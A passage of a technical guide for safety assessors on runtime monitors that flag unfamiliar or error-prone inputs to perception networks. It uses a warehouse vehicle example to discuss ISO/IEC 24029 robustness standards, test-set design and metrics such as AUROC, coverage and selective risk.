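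Combining monitors that detect different problems can catch more failures. *Physical AI* describes a robot system in which one detector flags erratic movements and another checks whether the task is progressing. Together they identified 18% more failures than either did alone.

A monitor can also become less effective without changing. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put a cube in a tray while a fixed vision-language model judged from a low camera whether it had succeeded. Training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. But among the attempts that left the cube hanging in the gripper, the share that the model wrongly accepted rose from 31.1% to 50.0%. The remaining failures more often left the cube just below the top of the tray's rim, so the rim hid the gap under the cube from the camera.

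Overall safety still improved, since undetected failures of this kind fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. But the monitor's old detection rate would be wrong for the new robot. The same could happen in the warehouse if the maker retrains the network on foggy images and the remaining misses are mostly workers hidden behind pallets. An assessor should therefore ask for new monitor tests after every update to the model, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

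### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping the vehicle, treated as safe so far, can itself create a hazard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicle's route crosses a lane used by fast forklift trucks, and that false alarms stop it in the lane 200 times in 10,000 crossings. If a forklift hits the vehicle in one such stop in 1,000, the false alarms cause an average of 0.2 collisions. If the monitor prevents 0.05 collisions with workers over the same number of crossings, it causes four collisions for every one it prevents. An assessor should ask for the real numbers wherever a stop creates a hazard.

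An aircraft on final approach cannot stop. With all three monitors running, Dario and colleagues caught about half of the network's errors but rejected about 41% of all images, most of which the network had read correctly. They concluded that this availability is too low for safety-critical use. A landing system that loses its runway position this often needs another source of guidance for much of the approach.

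In such cases, the fallback has to continue the task for a while, so it becomes a safety function that needs its own evidence. The warehouse maker might have the vehicle clear the forklift lane at walking pace, using a laser scanner and floor markers, and stop in a bay on the other side. The assessor would want to see this work in fog, since fog triggers it. The fallback should not depend on the camera or the network. The tests should also start from every position and speed at which the monitor could raise a flag, including halfway through a turn, and show what happens if a pallet is blocking the bay.

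The system also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. If the novelty score hovers between 4.8 and 5.2, a vehicle with a single threshold will switch back and forth between the network and the backup. The maker could require the score to stay below 4 for ten seconds before the network takes over again. TR 5469 supports asking about this rule because it calls for a specification of how the system recovers from dangerous states after an unsafe output.

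Handing over to a person does not remove the need for evidence, and TR 5469 acknowledges that human oversight can add risks. In its example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road can't understand why the automated car is driving so carefully, and takes control. Tests of human takeover should therefore include situations in which the system is right to be cautious, and check whether the person can tell why.

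## Defining the domain of use and building the test sets

A design review can show that a monitor might work. To test whether it does, the assessor needs images the monitor should flag and images it should accept, and someone has to define the boundary between them. The international documents closest to this problem are the three parts of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks.

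Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report, so it surveys methods without setting requirements. A European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), reproduces it. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is an International Standard on mathematical proof. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. Its enquiry version is dated 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Serbia's catalogue lists 28 April 2026 as the enquiry's closing date, and ISO's committee list shows no later stage. An assessor who borrows from Part 3 should cite its clauses by heading, because clause numbers often change before publication.

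### Goals that a test can fail

Part 1 defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so the workflow in Part 1 starts with a stated goal. ISO/IEC's example of a bad goal is that the network has to be robust to inputs unlike its training data. The same network could meet this goal fully or not at all, depending on which of those inputs the tester picks. Whether a monitor "flags unfamiliar images" likewise depends on which unfamiliar images the tester picks.

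The improved goal in Part 1 limits the inputs to the same domain, whether real or hypothetical, and refers to a list of metrics, but it still has no pass mark. For the warehouse vehicle, a goal with one might read: "With visibility between 5 and 15 metres, the monitor flags at least 95% of the images in which the network misses a person less than 10 metres away."

After setting the goal, the tester plans the tests, runs them, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system passed. If it didn't, the tester goes back to an earlier step and may add goals, change metrics or plan new tests. Developers need that freedom because tests can be faulty, but it also lets them adjust the tests until the monitor passes. The planning step produces a testing protocol, which records the rationale, objectives and design of the tests, so an assessor should ask for every version, not only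 the last.

Part 1 classifies the methods as statistical, formal or empirical. Statistical methods measure performance on a dataset and give reproducible results. A tester might count how many of 500 foggy images the monitor flags. Formal methods prove a property mathematically, for example that a flag always leads to a stop command. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. An engineer might observe a week of driving in a customer's cold store. ISO/IEC expects evaluators to combine the methods, since each covers only some aspects of robustness.

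According to Part 1, no general method exists for judging whether a dataset is relevant, and people must often use their own judgement. The maker's choice of test images is therefore open to challenge like any other engineering judgement.

One remark in Part 1 comes close to describing a monitor. In a passage on adversarial examples, ISO/IEC notes that a system can signal a problem when it meets an input pattern that a test has already exposed. Such a monitor would detect only known patterns, so it would not flag fog that nobody had tested.

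### Drawing the boundary

In Part 2, ISO/IEC defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a network, characterised by attributes of the environment. These attributes "shall" be clearly defined and should have bounds. In an example about face capture, faces measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, more than 70% of the face is typically visible, and performance degrades once the camera angle passes certain limits. This is detailed enough that someone outside the development team could measure an image and determine whether it falls within the domain.

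"Normal warehouse conditions" doesn't allow that. The vehicle's maker might instead write the following, with invented values:

| Attribute | Inside the domain | Just outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 30 metres or more | 12 metres, in fog from the cold store |
| Light | 100 to 1,000 lux, no direct sun on the lens | Low sun through an open loading door |
| Posture | Standing or walking | Crouching beside a pallet |
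| Clothing | Blue overalls or yellow vests | A new grey uniform |
| Lens | Clean and dry | Frosted at the edges |

The posture row should worry an assessor because it excludes crouching people from the domain, and people crouch in warehouses every day. With this exclusion, the network's failures to detect crouching workers don't count as errors within the domain. The monitor then has to flag crouching people, which it may do badly because posture changes only a small part of the image. If the network can't detect them and the monitor can't flag them, the vehicle isn't suitable for a place where people crouch, however the table defines the domain.

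Rarity doesn't justify excluding a condition either. In Part 3, ISO/IEC treats outliers and rare events within the domain as part of in-domain robustness. An assessor can compare the table with the customer's accident records, shift plans and cleaning schedule to see which conditions the vehicle will encounter.

The draft describes two ways to find the relevant conditions. Engineers break the intended domain into parts such as weather, lighting and road conditions (top-down), and they collect failures from the field to look for categories they missed (bottom-up). Engineers would probably think of fog on their own but might never think of the grey uniform. Field reports would reveal it, though perhaps only after a near miss. A maker with a new product and no field data therefore has a weaker basis for its table.

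### What a proof covers

BSI's rationale for Part 2 is partly that tests on some inputs may not be representative of others, and that nobody can test every input. A proof avoids this problem by covering a whole set of inputs at once. Engineers describe the network as a mathematical function, state a requirement and run a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

A proof has the form "for every input x in the set D, the output f(x) has property P". Suppose the network detects a worker in one clear picture. D could be all versions of that picture with brightness raised or lowered by up to 10%, and P could be that the network still detects the worker. A successful proof covers all of those versions, far more than anyone could test.

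The proof does not cover images outside D, where the network may either find or miss the worker. Small changes are enough to put an image outside D, such as making it 11% brighter or taking it a second later, after the worker has moved half a step to the left. No change of brightness turns the original picture into the later one. ISO/IEC calls such properties local and acknowledges the drawback that the guarantee does not extend even to the other pictures in the test dataset.

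Global properties hold for all possible inputs, but engineers can specify them only when each input has a clear meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, which Part 2 mentions. An engineer can state a valid range for a distance or a speed, but not for an individual pixel. An 8-bit colour image with n pixels can take at most 256^(3n) forms, so Part 2 classes the set of all such images as bounded. Almost all of these images look like static, and nobody has a formula for picking out the ones that show a warehouse.

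When a maker advertises a network as "formally verified under ISO/IEC 24029-2", the assessor should ask what the domain D was, because under Part 2 a stability criterion (one that concerns whether the output stays the same) "shall" define at least the domain and the output values to which it applies.

### What a proof could show about a monitor

A monitor also turns an input into an output, so engineers can apply formal methods to it, though these will work best on its simplest parts. They could prove that every novelty score above 5 produces a stop command. For a monitor with a hand-set contrast limit, they could prove that every one of the 256^(3n) possible images that falls below the limit raises a flag. Attempting these proofs would expose a rounding error or a forgotten case in the code.

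A learned novelty score is harder. Engineers could imitate fog by blending a clear image I with a uniform grey image G:

I(t) = (1 − t) × I + t × G

Here t is the share of grey. They could try to prove that the score stays above 5 for every t between 0.4 and 0.8. Tests at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 might all raise flags even if the score dips to 4 at 0.63, and a proof would rule out such a dip. However, the proof would cover only one aisle and one formula. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and leaves drops on the lens.

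Part 2 also covers reachability, which is whether a system acting in its environment can get into a given set of states. For the vehicle, the states to avoid are those in which it touches a worker. Using the stopping distance of 3.4 metres worked out earlier, engineers could prove that a vehicle moving at up to 2 metres per second always stops in time if the worker is more than 3.4 metres away and the flag comes within 0.5 seconds. The proof assumes that the floor is dry and that the flag is raised, so engineers still have to test whether fog raises one.

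Proofs and monitors can also support each other. Suppose engineers have proved that the speed controller behaves safely at speeds from 0 to 2 metres per second and on floor slopes up to 3%. A simple monitor can check both values and raise a flag when either leaves its range and the proof no longer applies. This works because sensors can measure speed and slope. It wouldn't work for "unfamiliar" conditions, because engineers can't prove anything about a set of conditions they can't define.

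### In-domain and OOD robustness

Part 3 covers the remaining tests. ISO/IEC explains its main distinction with a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany. In-domain robustness is how well the system handles background voices, a cheap microphone, a corrupted audio file, or technical terms borrowed from English, which are atypical but still part of German.

OOD robustness concerns how well the same system handles Austrian German, where some words and pronunciations differ. Testing it on Austrian speakers shows users how it will perform if they use it in Austria, but doesn't make Austria part of its intended domain. The organisation may choose one alternate domain, several (such as Austrian and Swiss German), or every form of German outside the intended one.

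Another of the draft's OOD examples is a change in the mix of speakers. The intended domain has equal numbers of men and women, but in use 80% of the speakers are men. Suppose the recogniser gets 96% of women's sentences right and 86% of men's. With equal numbers it scores 91%, and with 80% men it scores 0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 96 = 88%. Each recording is familiar, so a monitor that checks recordings one at a time would miss the change. Detecting it would require counting speakers over days or weeks. In the warehouse, a switch to night shifts could have the same effect if the network does worse in dim aisles that are still within the permitted range. A maker who claims that its monitor "handles OOD conditions" should explain whether that includes a change in the mix.

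The draft doesn't consistently separate its categories. Its section "In-domain robustness assessment" also discusses robustness to distribution shift, where data come from a statistically different source than the training data. Two makers could reasonably put the same foggy images in different categories, so the images matter more than the label.

### What Part 3 would have a maker write down

Before a statistical assessment, the organisation "shall" define and document the intended domain and its attributes. It must also state whether the assessment concerns in-domain or OOD robustness, and either what makes the circumstances atypical or which alternate domains it has chosen. If the method requires it, the organisation must then specify the expected behaviour in detail.

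For the vehicle, these entries might fit on a page. The domain is the one in the table above, the alternate domain is "aisles next to an open cold store", and the expected behaviour is "find the person or raise a flag within 0.5 seconds". A monitor would belong under expected behaviour, although the draft doesn't give one as an example there.

Other duties follow the system through its life. The right-hand column applies them to the monitor and is inference.

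| Stage | What ISO/IEC's draft would require | What an assessor could ask about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Document robustness objectives and metrics | Which failures of the network is it there to catch? |
| Design and development | Describe the data, and set new thresholds if new risks appear | Did the discovery of frost on the lens lead to a new threshold? |
| Verification and validation | Check each part of the domain against its threshold | Does a good average hide a bad aisle? |
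| Deployment | Consider changes in numerical precision where applicable | Did compressing the network for the vehicle's chip shift the novelty scores? |
| Operation | Regularly collect representative data and check the same thresholds | Who collects images from customers, and how often? |
| Continuous learning | Test on both the old and the new data | Does it still flag fog after a foggy week? |

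The deployment row is easy to overlook. If rounding lowers a borderline image's score from 5.1 to 4.9, the monitor in the vehicle will accept an image that the monitor in the laboratory flagged.

Organisations also have to set thresholds before the assessment. One method in Part 3 compares performance in expected and unexpected conditions. Suppose the network detects 98% of people in clear air and 93% in light fog, a drop of 5 percentage points. The system would count as robust if the threshold was 6 points and fail if it was 3. The draft doesn't specify a threshold, but tells organisations to consider the task, the domain, the context, existing knowledge and good practice.

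A bad network can pass a test that only limits the drop in performance between clear air and fog. A network that finds 60% of people in clear air and 58% in fog drops by only 2 points, so the test also needs to set a minimum level of performance. A monitor can also make the drop look small by rejecting nearly all the foggy images and leaving only the easiest ones for the comparison.

The rule on timing lets a maker choose a threshold to fit its results. An organisation that sets no threshold at inception has to set one during design and development, in the light of a baseline evaluation. A maker could measure a drop of 5 points in that evaluation, choose a threshold of 6 and then pass the formal assessment. The assessor should ask for the dated record of the threshold decision and the baseline images. If the same images appear in the final test, the maker knew the result when it chose the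 threshold.

### What Part 3 says about OOD detection

ISO/IEC accepts that robustness can come from technical or organisational measures. An assessment can therefore examine the AI system's own behaviour, or whether the conditions that trigger an organisational measure work properly. The draft gives the example of accurately detecting a perturbation so that the system can hand control to an operator.

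The draft addresses this case again only in a short clause headed "Other considerations that contribute to robustness assessment". The clause states that the statistical assessment "can pertain specifically to the capability of OOD detection" and describes OOD detection performance as the model's ability to flag inputs that are "completely out of the system's input data distribution domain".

ISO/IEC 24029-3 has no metric, threshold or test procedure for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. It doesn't mention how many ordinary inputs a detector may flag by mistake, how quickly it must raise the flag, or whether the operator has time to respond. It also doesn't require anyone to assess OOD detection. An assessor who reads "OOD detection assessed in line with ISO/IEC 24029-3" in a test report therefore learns almost nothing about what the maker did.

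The word "completely" is also a problem. Read literally, the clause covers a photograph of a bicycle but excludes the cases that the draft uses to explain OOD robustness, because Austrian German is not completely outside the distribution of German and a crouching worker is not completely outside the distribution of warehouse images.

An assessor could reasonably fill part of the gap with another of the draft's methods, "Targeted assessment of the system's response to a perturbation". The tester defines the correct response to a known change, then compares the percentage of failed test cases with a preset threshold. The draft's examples come from text processing, such as swapping neighbouring letters and checking that the output stays the same. The same method can test the monitor if the tester defines the correct response to fog as a flag. A monitor that flags every image would pass, though,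 so the test also has to include images of ordinary aisles.

The planned technical specification on uncertainty quantification might eventually provide more detail. ISO lists it at stage 20.00, the start of the preparatory stage, before the experts have produced a draft for the national bodies.

### Entropy, dropout and cross-validation

Some of the draft's other methods produce figures that a maker could mistake for evidence about a monitor. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

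H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

With two possible answers, the entropy H is 0 bits when the model assigns all the probability to one answer and 1 bit when it assigns 50% to each. ISO/IEC suggests that lower entropy across all predictions indicates greater robustness.

The earlier warehouse scenes show why that inference fails. The worker in the fog scored 0.03, so if the remaining 0.97 stands for "no person", the entropy is about 0.19 bits. The coat in the bright aisle scored 0.5, which gives 1 bit. By this measure, the network was more certain about the worker who was about to be hit than about the coat. A network that output "no person" with total certainty for every image would always have zero entropy, but it would never trigger a stop for a person.

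High entropy is still useful as a warning. To check whether low entropy is justified, the tester needs to know which images contain people.

Monte Carlo dropout, which compares repeated runs of the network on the same image, can mislead in the same scenes. The draft takes low variance across the runs to suggest robustness. Suppose five runs on the foggy image give 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, while five on the coat give 0.3, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The foggy image again looks like the safe one, because the fog hides the worker's outline and every run gives a similarly low value.

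ISO/IEC notes that makers can use dropout during operation as well as in design, and that the repeated runs require a lot of computation. If each run takes 50 milliseconds and the vehicle's computer does them one after another, 20 runs take a second, in which the vehicle travels 2 metres. The draft suggests using fewer runs, using faster hardware or applying dropout only to selected layers. Each of these changes the monitor, so results from the slower version may not apply to the changed one.

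Cross-validation can mislead in a similar way. Developers split their data into parts, train the network several times, each time holding back a different part for testing, and compare the results. The draft treats low variation as a sign that the model is robust and generalises well, but warns that the method gives only a rough estimate. If all the data come from dry aisles, the networks can get similarly good test results and still all perform badly in fog.

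Part 3 gives a narrower recommendation for methods that estimate robustness from the separability of the data or the curvature of the network's output. It recommends them for comparing networks but not for judging one in isolation. A good curvature score for a single network would therefore be weak evidence of its robustness, even if Part 3 were already a standard rather than a draft.

### Three types of test data

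ISO/IEC divides test data into three types, and a monitor needs all of them because each can reveal a different fault.

| Type of data | What it contains | What it can show about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Common dataset | Images representative of one domain | How often the monitor flags ordinary aisles |
| Instance-level contrastive data | Pairs of images that should differ only in the condition of interest | Whether fog itself raises the novelty score |
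| Set-level contrastive data | Separate sets of normal and abnormal images | Whether the monitor recognises fog in many real scenes |

A tester could make a contrasting pair by photographing a crouching dummy in an aisle, then opening the cold store to create fog and taking another picture from the same spot. If the monitor's score rises from 2 to 9, fog is the likely reason. If the score was already 8 in clear air, the monitor was reacting to something else, perhaps the dummy.

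Separate sets are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Suppose the maker takes its clear images in its own test hall and its foggy ones at a customer's site with a newer camera, and the monitor flags 96% of the foggy images. It might be responding to the fog, the customer's green racking or the newer camera. Testing it on a few hundred clear images from the customer's site would help to show which. If the monitor flags most of those too, the 96% is weak evidence that it detects fog. The draft would firmly support an assessor who raised this objection, because it requires that the main difference between the sets "shall" be the condition under test.

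The maker can select existing images, create new ones, search an archive for matching pairs or alter images it already has. In each case it would have to document and justify the process, including the selection criteria and any tools. A criterion such as "We removed images in which the person was not clearly visible" may be sensible for training data, but in a monitor's test set it removes cases the monitor needs to be tested on.

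### Near, far and combined departures

A near OOD input differs from the domain in one or two respects, such as a worker in a new uniform, while a far OOD input shows a different kind of scene, such as a car park or the inside of a lens cap. Far inputs are generally easier to flag because so much of the image changes. They are often less dangerous too, since a vehicle driving in an aisle is unlikely to encounter a scene like a car park.

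Suppose the maker photographs 100 scenes in each of the conditions below, always with a person in the vehicle's path. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Network finds the person | Monitor raises a flag | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aisle | 98 | 2 | 2 |
| Glare | 90 | 40 | 4 |
| Crouching person | 85 | 10 | 13 |
| New uniform | 94 | 15 | 5 |
| All three together | 35 | 45 | 38 |

The right-hand column covers the cases in which the vehicle drives on towards the person. Glare changes the whole image, so the monitor flags it often, but in 34 of the 40 flagged images the network has found the person anyway. Crouching changes much less of the image, and the monitor flags only two of the 15 images in which the network misses a crouching person.

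Multiplying the network's three success rates (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.94), we would expect it to find about 72 people when all three conditions occur together, but it finds only 35 (last row). Without glare, the network could still recognise a crouching person in grey by their outline, but glare washes that outline out. The monitor doesn't make up for this, because it flags fewer than half of the images.

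Part 3 would require makers to test perturbations separately whenever possible and also in "meaningful combinations". It doesn't define "meaningful", and testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten departures from the domain can combine in 1,013 ways even if each is only present or absent. A sensible maker would start with conditions that share a cause. Opening the loading door lets in low sunlight and lorry drivers in unfamiliar uniforms, some of whom crouch to check a pallet. Opening the cold store brings fog, padded suits and a wet floor. An assessor who has spent a morning at the customer's site can probably name more such combinations than a maker who has only looked at the dataset.

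### How convenient data flatter a monitor

Far OOD images are easy to collect. Suppose the maker downloads 900 pictures of streets, kitchens and animals, adds the 100 glare images and reports a single detection rate for the combined set. The monitor flags 891 of the downloaded pictures and 40 of the glare images, a rate of 93.1%. On the four near OOD conditions in the table, the same monitor with the same threshold flags 110 of 400 images, or 27.5%.

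Both figures are correct, but neither is a fair measure of safety. The first mainly shows that the monitor can distinguish kitchens from warehouses. The second counts the monitor as wrong for accepting images of a new uniform, even though the network handled them well. A maker should report each condition separately and state whether the network succeeded on the images that the monitor accepted. If the conditions are combined into a single rate, the maker can raise the score by adding more kitchen images to the test set.

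Artificial fog is also easy to add to images. If the maker uses the same blending formula to develop the monitor and to test it, the monitor may have learned to recognise only the formula. A smaller set of images from a real cold store would show whether the result carries over to real fog.

A 30-second drive past the cold store, filmed at ten images a second, yields 300 pictures of one patch of fog and one worker. If the maker divides them at random between development and testing, nearly every test image will be almost identical to one the developers have already used. Part 3 recommends that test data be semantically independent of the training data as far as is reasonably practical, which a random split of these images would not achieve. The maker could instead reserve whole days, aisles or customers' sites for the final test. The same separation should apply to the images the maker used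 to choose the threshold of 5, since a threshold tuned to one foggy morning may not suit another.

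## Measuring what the monitor catches and what it rejects

The maker runs the monitor on the test sets and reports the results. An assessor then has to check what the reported figures measure, because the same results can give a detection rate of 90% even though the monitor missed three quarters of the network's errors.

### A good detector that leaves most errors in place

In this example, again with invented figures, the warehouse vehicle's camera takes 10,000 images. Of these, 9,900 are familiar and 100 are unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD). The network is wrong on 1% of the familiar images and 30% of the unfamiliar ones. The monitor flags 5% of the familiar images and 90% of the unfamiliar ones. Within each group, the monitor is no more likely to flag a network error than a correct result.

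| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Network errors | 99 | 30 | 129 |
| Flags | 495 | 90 | 585 |
| Accepted images | 9,405 | 10 | 9,415 |
| Errors among accepted images | about 94 | 3 | about 97 |

With the monitor, the vehicle gets a result for about 94% of images, and about 1.03% of those are wrong, compared with 1.29% of the network's results without it. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are for unfamiliar images.

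The monitor achieves little because most images are familiar. The network seldom fails on a familiar image, but there are 99 times as many of them as unfamiliar ones, so they account for 99 of the 129 errors. A perfect OOD detector, which flagged all 100 unfamiliar images and nothing else, would leave all 99 of those errors, an error rate of exactly 1%. The imperfect monitor leaves two fewer because its false alarms happen to remove about five errors on familiar images.

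These results assume that false alarms fall at random. Suppose a second monitor also flags 495 familiar images, but those images include half of the network's 99 errors. About 53 errors, or 0.56% of the results, would then remain instead of 97. Both monitors have a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, so an assessor who saw only those two figures couldn't tell the monitors apart.

The mix of images matters as well. If u is the share of unfamiliar images, d the detection rate, a the false alarm rate, and e₁ and e₂ the network's error rates on familiar and unfamiliar images, then for a monitor that flags at random within each group:

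coverage = (1 − u)(1 − a) + u(1 − d)

selective risk = [(1 − u)(1 − a)e₁ + u(1 − d)e₂] ÷ coverage

With u at 20% instead of 1%, the same monitor cuts errors from 6.8% to about 1.7% of results, and 82% of the images it flags are unfamiliar. A maker whose test set is 20% foggy images could truthfully report those figures, even though a customer with 1% foggy images would see almost no improvement. An assessor can estimate the improvement for that customer by putting the customer's own mix of images into the formulas.

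Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. The first monitor cut the errors on unfamiliar images from 30 to 3. If most of those 30 were people the network had missed, and most of the other 99 were coats it had mistaken for people, the monitor prevents far more harm than the drop from 1.29% to 1.03% suggests. The maker should therefore count missed people separately from needless stops.

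### Which question each measure answers

The last column gives each measure's value for the first monitor at its threshold, where one threshold is enough to calculate it.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Flagged unfamiliar images ÷ all unfamiliar images | How many unfamiliar images does the monitor flag? | 90% |
| False alarm rate | Flagged familiar images ÷ all familiar images | How often does it flag an ordinary image? | 5% |
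| AUROC | P(s₂ > s₁) + ½ P(s₂ = s₁) | How well do the scores rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones? | Needs all scores |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection | False alarm rate at the threshold that flags 95% of unfamiliar images | What would it cost to flag nearly all of them? | Needs another threshold |
| Coverage | Accepted images ÷ all images | How often does the system give a result? | 94.15% |
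| Selective risk | Errors among accepted images ÷ accepted images | How often is a result wrong? | 1.03% |
| Risk-coverage curve | Selective risk at every possible coverage | How many results must the system give up to make fewer errors? | One point only |
| Expected calibration error | Σ (n ÷ N) × gap between accuracy and average confidence | Can users read the confidence as a probability? | Needs confidences |

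AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. If three familiar images score 1, 2 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 9, the unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5.

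The detection rate, the false alarm rate at either threshold and the AUROC for unfamiliar images don't depend on whether the network's outputs are correct. With the same images and scores, they would be the same even if the network were wrong on every image.

Researchers also use the same names for different quantities. Many papers use "FPR95" for the false alarm rate at 95% detection. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses "FPR@95" for the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. The monitor in the example scores 10% by that definition, because its threshold accepts 95% of familiar images and 10% of unfamiliar ones. *GEM-FI* (2026), a paper on uncertainty estimates, treats unfamiliar inputs as the "positive" class, so a false positive is a familiar image that the detector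 flags.

Coverage also has more than one definition. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, calculate it from familiar images only and count every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. The example's coverage would then be 95% and its selective risk about 1.1%. Counting accepted unfamiliar images as errors makes sense when the object belongs to none of the classifier's classes, because any answer must be wrong, but it makes less sense for fog, where the network may still find the worker. An assessor should therefore ask for the formula behind every figure.

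### Why averages cannot replace results at the threshold

AUROC summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds, but the vehicle uses only one. Suppose 5% of ordinary images show strong reflections and get an uncertainty score of 10, the other 95% score below 4, and every foggy image scores 9. Each foggy image scores higher than 95% of the ordinary ones, which gives an excellent AUROC of 0.95. But if the customer tolerates false alarms on at most 2% of ordinary images, the maker has to set the threshold above 10, and the monitor misses every foggy image.

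Makers can also condense the risk-coverage curve into a single number, the area under it (AURC). Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, a small study of reject options, gives the formula for N images in order of rising score:

AURC = (1 ÷ N) × Σ Rₖ

Rₖ is the error rate among the k images with the lowest scores, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N. Lower values are better. The hypothetical monitors below have the same error rate when no images are rejected, and an average over five coverages replaces the full calculation.

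| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A, selective risk | 0% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.80% | 1.29% | 0.43% |
| Monitor B, selective risk | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.40% | 1.29% | 0.58% |

Monitor A has the better average, but its advantage is at coverages of 60% and below, where the vehicle would hardly move. If the warehouse needs a result for 80% of images, monitor B makes half as many errors as A.

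AURC also gives confident errors far more weight than others. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that an error with high confidence adds to the risk at many coverage levels. Among 10,000 images, an error on the image with the lowest uncertainty score adds about 93 times as much to the AURC as an error on the image with the 9,000th-lowest. At 94% coverage the vehicle acts on both results, and either error could cause it to hit someone. The extra weight is useful for penalising confident mistakes in research, but it does not reflect the risk at the threshold in use.

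A variant called generalised risk divides the number of errors among accepted images by the number of all images, not just the accepted ones. In the 10,000-image example it is 0.97%. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports it together with selective risk. A maker could halve the generalised risk by rejecting half of all images at random, although the remaining results would be no more reliable. Counting rejected images as correct diagnoses would also make a system look better than it is. The thyroid study avoids this by assigning those images to a radiologist without counting them as correct.

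Coverage at a fixed risk is closer to what an assessor needs. *SIEVES* (2026) uses this measure for models that answer questions about pictures. The evaluator chooses a tolerable error rate and measures how many questions the model can answer without exceeding it. The paper tests error rates from 1% to 30%, and its main results show the lowest rate at which at least one method still answered a tenth of the questions. For the vehicle, an assessor could ask what coverage remains if no more than 0.5% of accepted results may be wrong. The maker would still have to fix the threshold beforehand and show that it keeps errors within that limit on new images.

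### What calibration error leaves out

The calibration error was 2.8 percentage points in the earlier example with two confidence groups. In the formula, n is the number of images in a group and N is the total number of images.

Averaging within a group can hide serious overconfidence in one condition. Suppose a group contains 1,000 images, all with 90% confidence. The network is right on 92% of the 900 clear images and 72% of the 100 foggy ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, so the group adds nothing to the calibration error even though confidence in fog is 18 points too high. The maker should calculate the error separately for each condition, although rare conditions may supply too few images for a reliable estimate.

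Better calibration does not necessarily make a monitor better at rejecting errors. A maker can rescale the confidences to match the observed accuracy without changing how the images are ranked. This lowers the calibration error but leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged, because the same splits between accepted and rejected images are still possible. Rescaling therefore helps a radiologist who reads the confidence as a probability, but not a vehicle that only compares it with a threshold.

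### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors

Researchers have tested whether detectors of unfamiliar inputs also find a network's errors, and the results depend heavily on the data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reported an early test that simulated a perfect detector by taking its answers from the labels. The test paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine kinds of unfamiliar data and used two networks, for a total of 54 scenarios. When the unfamiliar images showed objects that the network had no category for, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios. It did worse on altered images and deliberate attacks.

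The test sets contained far more unfamiliar images than most deployed systems would receive. In the 10,000-image example, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images misses 77% of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking for OOD detection differed from the ranking for error detection. A developer who picks the monitor with the best OOD score may therefore pick the wrong one for safety. One of the monitors caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75% when it was built without the training images that the network had misclassified, with no noticeable rise in the share of needless flags. An assessor can ask whether the maker also left out such images.

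In more recent work on familiar images alone, Gogulapati trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and compared five scores for finding its errors. The network was wrong on 7.08% of the test images. The AUROC here measures how well a score ranks errors above correct results, unlike the AUROC for unfamiliar images. It was 0.92 for the network's own confidence and 0.82 for a distance within the network's internal representation. Combining the distance with two confidence measures gave 0.88, so adding the distance made the monitor worse.

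Gogulapati then used separate images to set thresholds, aiming for no more than 5% of accepted results to be wrong. Using entropy, one of the confidence measures, the monitor accepted 84.8% of test images, and 2.05% of those results were wrong. Using the combination that included distance, it accepted 80.6%, and 2.21% were wrong. This is good evidence that a distance score does not always help detect errors on familiar inputs, although it comes from one training run with a deliberately simple distance. The test contained no unfamiliar images, so it doesn't show whether distance would help in fog.

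The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues covers both situations. On ordinary test images, the network was wrong 20.2% of the time. A monitor of brightness and other image properties removed errors on 4.1% of all images, and a monitor of the network's internals removed errors on 4.0%. The first also discarded correct results on 15.0% of all images, compared with 6.6% for the second. An assessor who compared only the errors removed would rate the two monitors as equal and miss that the first discarded more than twice as many correct results.

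### Shifts that are easy to see and shifts that do harm

How easily a change in the data can be detected can be a poor guide to how much it harms a model's predictions. *CURE-OOD* (2026) compares the two for models that predict how long patients will survive, using 16 combinations of task and change in how the data were acquired. Even for HazardDev, one of three representative detection methods, the correlation between detection performance and the loss in prediction quality was only 0.258, or 0.050 when calculated from ranks. Some easily detected changes did little harm, while others that badly degraded the predictions were only moderately detectable.

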